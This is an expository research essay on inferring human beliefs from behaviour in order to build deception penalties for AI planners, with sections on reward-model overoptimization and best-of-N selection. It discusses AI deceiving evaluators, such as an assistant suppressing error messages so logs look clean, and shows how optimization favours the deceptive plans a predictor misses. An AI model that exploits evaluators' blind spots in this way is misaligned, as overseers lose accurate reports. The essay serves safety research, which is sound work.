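People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Since the impossibility result also applies to people, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. For example, the assumption that people generally dislike getting wet rules out Ann's twin, but separating Ann from Ben would take an assumption about how much each of them dislikes it. Further data could also help, such as bets, reports of beliefs, or behaviour on tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour.

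Another reply is that a developer may not need to know a person's beliefs. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an inferred reward need not match a person's real intentions if the purpose is only to imitate the person. Likewise, the robot car that merged in front of another driver needed to know whether the driver would slow down, not what the driver believed.

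This reply mostly fails for a deception check. The penalty is λF(b̂, s), and predictors that make the same umbrella predictions can infer different beliefs b̂ and so disagree about F. Their umbrella predictions may also diverge later. Suppose someone convinces both Ann and Ben that the chance of rain is 0.25. Ann's log-odds drop to 0.25 × 4 − 1 = 0, so she now carries the umbrella on half of all mornings. Ben already believed this, so he still carries his on 73 per cent of mornings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this difficulty for AI agents. When an agent's past behaviour fits several models of the world, it examines which actions remain possible after conditions change.

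The planner's own influence makes behaviour even harder to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it. In their formal version, three explanations fit what a person does with and without the manipulation. The person may be acting rationally on a new want. The manipulation may have overridden the person's judgment and still, by coincidence, led them to what they now want. Or the person may want what they always wanted, while the manipulation makes them act against it. A house seller whose predictor learns from visits faces the same ambiguity, since a buyer who visits because they wrongly believe the house has a garage looks much like one who doesn't care about garages.

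A developer could try to base the penalty only on buyers' actions. One random group of buyers would hear the seller's pitch, another would get the plain facts, and the seller would be penalized for any difference in how many came to the showing. This avoids guessing at beliefs, but it requires real buyers and misses any false belief that leaves the number of visits unchanged.

### Learning human biases from data

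A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student may have misjudged the work, or may enjoy writing through the night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses a case like this to motivate the idea that a neural network might learn people's biases when nobody knows what they are.

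They tested the idea on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person planned optimally. Two gave too much weight to near-term rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two had false beliefs about how likely a move was to slip. A noisy version of each brought the total to twelve. The network served as D, taking a map and a set of rewards and producing a policy. Once it was trained, the researchers could also use it to infer rewards, by adjusting them until the network's policy matched the observed one.

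Because of the impossibility result, the researchers had to make assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar grids, and they tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they knew the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations and inferred the rest. In the other, they knew no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards to fit the demonstrations.

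To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned. The table averages the paper's results separately over the six noise-free people, the six noisy ones and all twelve.

| Method | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
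| Learned biases, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned biases, person assumed near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no learned biases | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Among the neural networks, those that learned the biases did better on average than those that assumed a fixed model. The paper nevertheless concludes that using a neural network as a planner reduces performance by much more than learning the biases improves it. It cites the optimal person, for whom the exact algorithm earned 98.1 per cent and the two learned versions about 86 to 87 per cent. The exact algorithm also did better for every other noise-free person. But it often failed badly with noisy people, earning under 9 per cent in two cases, so the conclusion is too strong for the full set of results. The loss from using a network also reflects the technology of 2019. Better learned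 planners would reduce it, but they would still need the assumptions.

One variant predicted behaviour well but inferred rewards badly. For this variant, the researchers dropped the initial training on an optimal planner and alternated between updating the network and updating the rewards. It predicted 63.0 per cent of the optimal person's moves in new grids, against 62.0 per cent for the version with known rewards. Planning for its inferred rewards earned only −4.2 per cent of the maximum, against 86.9 per cent for the other version. A developer using only predictive accuracy would have had no reason to reject it.

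The experiment scored inferred rewards and never tried to recover anyone's beliefs. Shah and colleagues list that as future work.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people think will be at least slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much a small error in that assumption can distort the inferred reward. It measures the distortion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and inferred rewards rank all policies in the same order.

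A mistake about the size of β is harmless. In the umbrella example, doubling β and halving both L and c changes neither Ann's behaviour nor what she prefers. But any error in the rate at which the person discounts the future, however small, makes a guarantee better than 0.5 impossible. The same is true of errors in the transition function, which gives the probabilities of what happens after each action and is the closest thing in these models to a person's beliefs about the world.

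In an invented case, a researcher assumes that someone puts the chance of rain at 25 per cent. The person gains 300 from an outing if it rains and loses 100 if it doesn't, so the outing's expected value is 0.25 × 300 − 0.75 × 100 = 0, and the stakes would not affect the person's choice. If the person actually puts the chance at 26 per cent, the outing is worth 4, and the person tends to go. The researcher then infers a mild liking for outings and misses the possible gain of 300 and loss of 100.

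These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate note that limiting which rewards a person could have might avoid some of them. They also concern inferring rewards, whereas a deception check would assume the rewards and infer the belief. In Ann's case, overestimating L by 10 per cent moves her inferred belief only from 0.50 to about 0.45. It is unclear how often the effect would be this small in realistic cases.

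People who change their minds over time pose a further problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and a later benefit has a reward of 30. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. The paper proves that the behaviour of people who discount in this way generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. A check for whether a gym deceives its members would have a related difficulty, since a member who never comes may have falsely believed that they would, or may have liked the idea of being a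 member.

Biases can also make inference easier. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments and gave the inference method the correct model of each. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality revealed more about the person's rewards than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed, and their behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify their preferences.

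The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the results were sometimes worse than making no inference at all. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better. Optimism and the illusion of control, both false beliefs about how likely things are to happen, were among the most informative biases. The inference method took these false beliefs as input, whereas a deception check would have to find them.

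## What extra data and assumptions make beliefs identifiable

Ann and Ben carry their umbrellas equally often because their choices depend only on pL, the product of how likely they think rain is (p) and how much they would lose by getting wet (L). To separate p from L, a researcher needs data in which one changes by a known amount, or an assumption that fixes one.

### Bets

Suppose a researcher pays Ann an amount Δ whenever she has her umbrella with her and it rains. Carrying the umbrella now earns her pΔ on average, on top of the expected loss it avoids, so her log-odds of carrying it become

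β(p(L + Δ) − c).

The researcher also charges a fee for carrying the umbrella, which raises c. Each extra unit of fee lowers the log-odds of carrying it by β, and each extra unit of stake raises them by βp. The researcher can then divide βp by β to get p without knowing L.

Ann and Ben both start with log-odds of 1. A fee of 1 lowers both to 0, so β is 1 for each. Adding a stake of 4 raises Ann's log-odds to 0.5 × (4 + 4) − 1 = 3 and Ben's to 0.25 × (8 + 4) − 1 = 2, so Ann carries her umbrella on 95 per cent of mornings and Ben on 88 per cent. The log-odds rose by 0.5 per unit of stake for Ann and 0.25 for Ben. Because β is 1, these are their beliefs. The method also works for Dina, who tends to pick the worse option. A fee makes her carry the umbrella more often, so the researcher can tell that her β is negative.

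This method assumes that people prefer more money to less. Someone who hated money and usually chose wrongly would respond to the stakes just as Ann does. Few people would object to that assumption, but the method also requires money to be worth as much to Ann when it rains as when it is dry. When this condition fails, decision theorists say that Ann has state-dependent utility, which the economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni both studied.

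Suppose Ann drives a taxi. She earns plenty on rainy days, so an extra pound is worth only a third as much to her as on dry days. She believes the chance of rain is 0.5. Each pound of the stake, which she gets only if it rains, is worth 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 to her. Each pound of the fee, which she pays in any weather, is worth 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3. The researcher divides 1/6 by 2/3 and concludes that Ann believes the chance of rain is 0.25. That happens to be the true chance, so a deception check would still miss her false belief.

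If money is worth k times as much to Ann in the rain, her bets measure her odds of rain multiplied by k, so the data again determine only a product. The resulting error is often small, though. If k were 1.1, the researcher would put Ann's belief at 0.52 instead of 0.50.

Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility needs preferences that go beyond choices. Ann's preference for dry days over wet ones might be an example, since she cannot act on it. The literature usually holds that the problem is solvable only when people can influence which state occurs, because their efforts then give some indication of which state they prefer. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes both this view and the view that all models of belief are equally exposed to the problem.

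Checking the bets themselves would probably not reveal the problem in Ann's case. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* describes a way to measure how much people value different sums of money without knowing their beliefs. The analyst uses bets on one event to find the sum that a person treats as halfway in value between two others, then tests whether bets on another event give the same sum. Ann would pass this test, because dividing the value of every sum by three doesn't change which sum is halfway.

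Bets could supply training data for a belief predictor when the stakes are small and the facts are easy to verify. A house buyer who has just heard the remark about parking could bet on whether the house has a garage. But offering the bet might make the buyer suspicious, and the result would apply only to what the buyer believes after that particular remark.

### Tasks with known goals

A researcher can also set the person's whole goal, for example by having them play a game. If the researcher knows what the player is trying to do, the player's mistakes carry information about how the player thinks the game works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that a player in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the value the player expects from the action:

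Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′.

R is the reward, V is the value of the state the player expects to reach, and γ is the discount factor. T is the player's belief about what each action does. The algorithm takes R as given and searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most likely.

A player's actions on a single task are not enough to identify their beliefs. A player who presses "left" and moves away from the target may believe that "left" leads straight to it, and the same explanation fits any button in any position. With several targets, a single T has to explain the player's actions on all of them. Reddy and colleagues simulated players on a 7-by-7 grid who were wrong about what their buttons did. Their algorithm inferred the players' beliefs more accurately as the number of targets grew, and the beliefs were easier to infer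 when a button was mislabelled in the same way everywhere on the grid. The algorithm can in principle learn R and T together, but they found that this usually makes the correct T too hard to learn.

The reverse experiment, which varies the environment to learn the rewards, also depends on an assumption about beliefs. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proved that watching an agent in a few well-chosen environments can identify its rewards, except for their scale and an added constant. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, which would generally require it to know how each one works.

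Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible flag positions was a separate task. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with computer assistance, in an order that varied between people. Players without assistance crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. In the inferred T, the game ran more slowly than the real one and had weaker forces.

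The assistant used this T to work out where the player was trying to go, then chose the action that would take them there in the real game. With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

| Statement | Alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
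| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The assistance clearly helped, although the average rating for "I didn't crash" stayed below the neutral 4. It is less clear whether the algorithm found what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues could not compare the inferred T with the players' real beliefs, which are unknown, so they treat the assistant's success as indirect evidence. Slow reactions would also fit the results, because a player who understood the physics perfectly but always fired a moment too late would do well in a slow game and badly in a fast one. The paper also mentions that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

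An assistant can help the player whether the cause is slow reactions or a false belief about gravity. A deception check has to distinguish the two, because otherwise it would attribute the false belief to a player who only has slow reactions.

The study also provides little evidence about differences between people. According to the appendix of *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, each player's assistant used a T learned from earlier players, and the T later learned from that player's own rounds was the same. The players may have shared one misconception, or the model may have been too coarse to show how they differed, since only one of its seven physical settings, the game speed, mattered much.

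To use this method on house buyers, a developer could pay participants to plan where they would keep a car if they lived in the house. A participant who plans to keep it in the garage presumably believes the house has one. But the algorithm assumes that beliefs stay fixed while the person acts. A planner that talks to people changes their beliefs, so participants would have to repeat the tasks after each kind of sales pitch.

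### Asking people what they believe

The most direct approach is to ask. A proper scoring rule pays people in such a way that they expect to earn most by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a researcher can ask Ann for the probability of rain, r, and pay her 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes p, her expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

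Only the last term depends on her answer, and she loses nothing from it when r = p. L, the fee and the umbrella don't affect which answer is best for her.

The incentive is weak near the best answer. If Ann reports 0.4 instead of 0.5, she loses 0.01 on average, or 1% of the maximum payment, so she has little reason to think hard. A risk-averse person will also move their answer towards 0.5, which guarantees a payment of 0.75 whether or not it rains. In theory, paying with chances to win a fixed prize removes this second effect, but it doesn't help with state-dependent utility. If Ann drives a taxi and money is worth a third as much to her in the rain, her best answer under the scoring rule is 0.25, the same wrong answer as with the bets.

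Scoring rules also require someone to find out the truth. A developer can check whether a house has a garage, but it is much harder to establish what a planner intends, so it would be hard to pay people for accurate beliefs about that. Asking questions can change beliefs too. A buyer who barely noticed the remark about parking may start to think about it when asked about a garage. The questions also have to cover the right subject. A researcher who asks only about the garage and the basement will miss a false belief about the neighbours.

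Even so, direct questions depend less on assumptions about what people want than bets or games do. They seem to be the best source of training data when the facts can be checked and the developer knows what to ask. The developer can later use the same questions to test a finished planner.

### Assuming a known belief model

Some researchers instead assume they know how an observer forms beliefs and infer what the observer wants. This matters for a deception check because developers often learn U(π) from people's judgments of a system's behaviour. If those people are mistaken about what the system did, U(π) can reward the wrong thing.

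Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of behaviours and the system learns a reward from their choices. The evaluators see only an observation o, such as a log file, and not the full sequence of events s. The belief matrix **B** has a row for each observation and a column for each possible sequence. The entry B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after seeing o, so each row is one belief b. If G(s) is how good the evaluator would consider s to be, the evaluator judges an observation by its expected value,

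(**B**G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over s.

The log-odds of preferring o to o′ are β[(**B**G)(o) − (**B**G)(o′)]. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine **B**G up to a constant, but they may not determine G.

Suppose an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages while it does so. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose also that an evaluator who sees this log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant suppressed errors, and values an ordinary success at 6 and a success with suppressed errors at 1. The evaluator then values the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. An evaluator with the same belief who valued the two outcomes at 5 and 10 would also value the log at 5.5. The two evaluators would make the same choices, but a system that learned the second set of values would prefer to suppress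 errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine G up to a constant and an ambiguity, which they write as

ker **B** ∩ im Γ.

The kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to G that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. The matrix Γ adds up single-step rewards into a total, and its image, im Γ, contains every G that some step-by-step reward could produce. If the two sets share only zero, the comparisons determine G up to the constant.

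Lang and colleagues tested this on four small software-installation problems with a simulated evaluator whose **B** they knew. Ordinary learning, which ignores the evaluator's limited view, failed to find the best policy in all four. Learning that took **B** into account found it in three. Only two of these successes support the theory, because in the third the theory predicted an ambiguity and they attributed the success to luck.

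Nobody will ever know **B** exactly, so a second theorem covers small mistakes. If the ambiguity is zero and the assumed matrix differs from **B** by at most a sufficiently small ρ, the inferred G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · C,

where C depends on **B** and Γ. Halving the error in the belief matrix halves the bound. But C can be very large when the evaluator's beliefs hardly vary between observations. Suppose an evaluator gives a good outcome a probability of 0.51 after one log and 0.49 after another. A researcher who assumes 0.52 and 0.48 will infer half the true difference in value between good and bad outcomes. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the same error of 0.01 in each distorts the inferred difference by only about 2 per cent.

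This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's finding that small errors about the world can ruin an inference about rewards. The difference is at least partly due to the condition of zero ambiguity, which rules out cases like the outing in the rain, where the stakes cancelled out and did not affect the person's choices.

The theorems assume the belief that a deception check needs, so they don't supply it. The same algebra shows that if a researcher knew G but not **B**, comparisons would give at most one number for each observation, its expected value. Many different beliefs give the same expected value when there are more than two possible sequences of events, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparisons with other known goals, much as Reddy and colleagues needed several landing sites.

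### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features rather than assigning probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced a log file. They also assume that the value of a behaviour is a weighted sum of its feature strengths. Each behaviour has true feature strengths, and each observation leads the evaluator to believe in certain strengths, which may be wrong. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the model and the evaluator's judgments together determine the value of every possible behaviour. This is guaranteed when the true strengths of every behaviour are a weighted sum of the strengths the evaluator believes in after different observations.

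One of their examples concerns people who evaluate computer code. In a simplified version with invented scores, programs have two features, validity and security vulnerabilities. An evaluator misses a hidden vulnerability in a valid program and gives the program a score of 1. If the evaluator never notices vulnerabilities, the scores contain no information about how bad they are, and a system could even learn to reward them.

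If a second valid program has a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, and it scores −4, then validity must be worth 1 and a vulnerability −5. A developer who knows what the evaluator noticed can then correct the first program's score from 1 to −4, even though the evaluator missed its vulnerability. Completeness therefore requires evaluators to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, but not every time.

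Developers don't have a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. A developer's model covers the true one if, for any values the person might have, it can reproduce both the true worth of every behaviour and the person's judgment of every observation. The developer's features may be quite different from the person's. One sufficient condition is that a single linear translation turns the developer's features into the person's, both for what really happened and for what the person believes happened. If the covering model is also complete, it leads to the correct values, but it may leave more ambiguity than the true model.

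Lang and Forré propose to build such models from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, using the network's internal activations as the features. To represent what a person believes, the developer would prompt or fine-tune the network to imitate a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might share the person's blind spots. The developer would then use people's judgments to fit a weight for each activation in the version that imitates the person, and apply those weights to the full network.

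The paper doesn't test this proposal, and Lang and Forré describe the imitation of human beliefs as its most speculative part. One reason for doubt is that a network can imitate a person's answers while its activations still represent the truth. Another is that language models have been poor at predicting how people's beliefs change. An earlier version of a network is also an odd stand-in for a person, since it might miss things that any child would notice and catch obscure errors that most people would miss. The robustness theorem has no counterpart yet for a model that only roughly covers the true one, which the paper leaves to future work.

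### Behaviour that nobody has measured

Bets, games and questions measure what people believe after behaviour they have already seen, but a planner compares many plans, most of them new to everyone. Each new kind of behaviour is a new row in the belief matrix, and data on the other rows don't determine its entries unless some assumption connects them. The robustness theorem doesn't help here, because it limits the harm from an error of size ρ in the matrix but not ρ itself.

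In the house sale, suppose a developer has measured what buyers believe after the seller says there is a garage and after the seller says there isn't. Those measurements alone don't determine what buyers will believe after the remark about parking. A structured predictor can estimate that belief with a rule such as Grether's, but the rule requires knowing how likely the seller is to make the remark if there is a garage and if there isn't. A predictor that doesn't connect the remark with garages will get those likelihoods wrong.

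With a complete feature model, once the developer knows what a vulnerability is worth to the evaluator, the same weight applies to programs the evaluator has never seen, provided the model recognizes their vulnerabilities. But F(b̂, s) also depends on whether the evaluator would notice those vulnerabilities, which the weight doesn't determine. Lang and Forré warn that even the inferred values may fail in use, because training a system against them changes which behaviours occur, and values that seemed accurate before training can then lead to poor choices.

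Researchers can repeat their questions and bets after each new kind of behaviour. That works for a seller with three possible statements, but a planner may compare thousands of plans before anyone measures what any of them makes people believe.

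## How optimization finds the predictor's errors

A belief predictor can be right about nearly every plan a planner compares and still be wrong about the one the planner carries out. Suppose one plan in ten would deceive the buyer, and the predictor has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each deceptive plan. The penalty rules out every deceptive plan the predictor catches. Any deceptive plan it misses outscores all the honest ones, because the false belief makes the buyer more likely to visit and the planner incurs no penalty.

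If the predictor raises no false alarms, it is right about 998 plans in 1,000. But the winning plan is honest only if the predictor catches every deceptive plan in the search. Among N plans there are N/10 deceptive ones, so the chance that the winner is deceptive is

1 − 0.98^(N/10).

With the same predictor, the risk is 2 per cent for 10 plans, 18 per cent for 100 and 87 per cent for 1,000. Halving the miss rate only lets the planner compare about twice as many plans at the same risk. To reduce the risk at 1,000 plans to 2 per cent, the predictor would have to miss no more than one in 5,000 deceptive plans.

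Most of this depends on the assumption that the planner always chooses a missed deception over an honest plan. The table compares this with two milder assumptions, in which the usefulness of plans is normally distributed and missed deceptions are, on average, either one standard deviation more useful than honest plans or no more useful.

| Number of plans | Missed deceptions always win | One standard deviation more useful | No more useful |
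|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

When deception doesn't raise a plan's score, comparing more plans doesn't favour it, and the risk stays near 0.2 per cent. If only one in a hundred missed deceptions outscores the honest plans and the rest never win, the risk is 2 per cent with 1,000 plans and rises to 86 per cent with 100,000.

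The risk also depends on whether the misses are independent. A search through 1,000 plans may include a hundred wordings of the remark about parking, and a predictor that misses one will probably miss most of them. If it either catches all the deceptive plans for a given house or misses them all, the risk is 2 per cent however many plans the planner compares. For the same reason, a second predictor helps only to the extent that it misses different plans.

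### When every prediction is slightly wrong

Real predictors make errors of all sizes. Write v for the score that a plan would get if the observer's belief were known, and e for what the predictor's error adds:

v = U(π) − λF(b, s)

e = λ[F(b, s) − F(b̂, s)]

The planner has access only to the sum, x = v + e. For the remark about parking, v is −0.20, e is 0.60 and x is 0.40.

Suppose that v and e are independent and normally distributed across plans, with variances σv² and σe², and measure both from their averages. To find the expected error of a plan with score x, split e into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, e = kx + r, and choose k so that r and x are uncorrelated. The covariance of e with x is σe², because v is independent of e, and the variance of x is σv² + σe². So k must be σe²/(σv² + σe²). Normally distributed variables of this kind are independent when they are uncorrelated,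 so r averages zero at every score. That leaves

E[e | x] = x · σe² / (σv² + σe²).

The planner chooses by x alone, so the formula also holds for the plan with the highest x. If σv is 1 and σe is 0.5, a fifth of that plan's score is error.

| Number of plans | Winner's expected score | Expected error | Expected v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 2.90 |

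The average error over all plans is still zero, but the estimates for selected plans run too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces this effect, called the optimizer's curse, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model that fits its training data best does worse on new data.

In this case v keeps rising, so more search always adds some value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives an equivalent formula for reward models, which predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and draws the same conclusion. This conclusion is less reassuring for a deception check, because the overlooked falsity, e/λ, grows with the winner's score. The planner does better overall because usefulness grows faster than hidden falsity, but the buyer is still misled about the garage.

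### The highest-scoring plans

The assumption of independent normal errors is convenient but probably wrong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study what happens without it when a system generates N candidates and picks the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Rank all possible candidates by score, let u be a candidate's position from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true value at that position. The winner's expected true value is

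∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The weight N u^(N−1) is concentrated near u = 1. With 64 candidates, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A predictor that fails only in the top 1 per cent would barely lower an average accuracy score, yet its failures would affect about half of the choices. Best-of-N gets worse with more candidates only if Q decreases somewhere, and a decrease confined to the very top has a visible effect only when N is large enough to select candidates from that range.

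The shape of Q near the top depends on how often very large errors occur. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and normal, the winner keeps improving. If the frequency of errors falls exponentially with their size, the improvement levels off. If very large errors are more common than that, an extreme score nearly always comes from a large error, and the winner is no better on average than a random candidate. Even with normal errors, the winner can be worse than a random candidate if the worst candidates have the largest errors.

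A deception check may well be in this last situation, since misleading hints are harder to predict than plain statements. Suppose honest plans score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One plan in ten is deceptive, and these score −1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 2 because the predictor's errors on them vary more. Deceptive plans then make up 25 per cent of plans scoring above 2, 65 per cent of those above 3 and 96 per cent of those above 4. The check correctly penalizes deception on average, but a planner that searches hard will still almost always choose a deceptive plan.

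Real reward models have shown milder effects than these examples. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Declines at the top were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, no reward model given both the question and the answer showed a clear decline. One model given only the answers performed best when selecting from 4 answers, and its share of correct answers was about 6 percentage points lower when selecting from all 256.

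Ordinary ranking accuracy was also more useful than the theory might suggest. It was about as good as a statistic computed only from the top-ranked answers at predicting where a limit on N would help. But a pool of 32 answers contains little information about the best one in a thousand, and the paper proves that no finite pool can rule out a decline when N is larger than the pool.

### Behaviour unlike the training data

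So far the plans have come from one fixed population, but search can also lead a planner to behaviour that the predictor's training data hardly cover, where the predictor has to extrapolate. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), strong optimization pushes systems into such regions, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

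Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself and keep rewarding it after it stops improving answers. A belief predictor trained on short sales talks could have the same flaw, and a planner could then lower the predicted falsity of a misleading remark by surrounding it with true details.

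The optimization method affects how far the planner can move from its starting policy. Best-of-N only chooses among outputs from the starting policy. If that policy uses some tactic with probability p, best-of-N uses it with probability at most Np, so when N is 1,000, a one-in-a-million tactic appears at most one time in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update changes what the policy samples next, so a tactic that was once very rare can become routine.

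Developers have worried about this since the early work on training language models from human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, partly to keep the summaries close to those the reward model had seen. Human judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples.

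### The curves for reward models

Measuring overoptimization takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

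One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a passable one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then declined as the number of candidates grew.

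Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

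For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows slowly with N. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 candidates and return to zero only at about 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as different Goodhart effects. They attribute the gap between α and the growth of the proxy score to selection for noise, as in the normal example, and β mostly to behaviour outside the training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they lost less to optimization. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

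The curves can also be used to estimate the benefit of retraining. If a developer retrains the reward model on fresh feedback k times, each after an equal share of the total distance d, the final gold score is higher by βd log k than without retraining, assuming α and β stay constant and d remains additive. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic because the evaluator and the policy can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

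### What later work changes

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

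The best of n independent normal draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. A limit of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers, while M comparisons can carry information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of these two numbers limits the achievable gain. K should therefore grow with log M, because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimization. The achievable gain also grows slowly with data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41 per cent.

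To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in each proxy's best gold score. Plain log M did nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues selected only among answers that a fixed model had already written, and they leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

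Dropping the separate reward model does not seem to avoid the problem. Some methods train the policy directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

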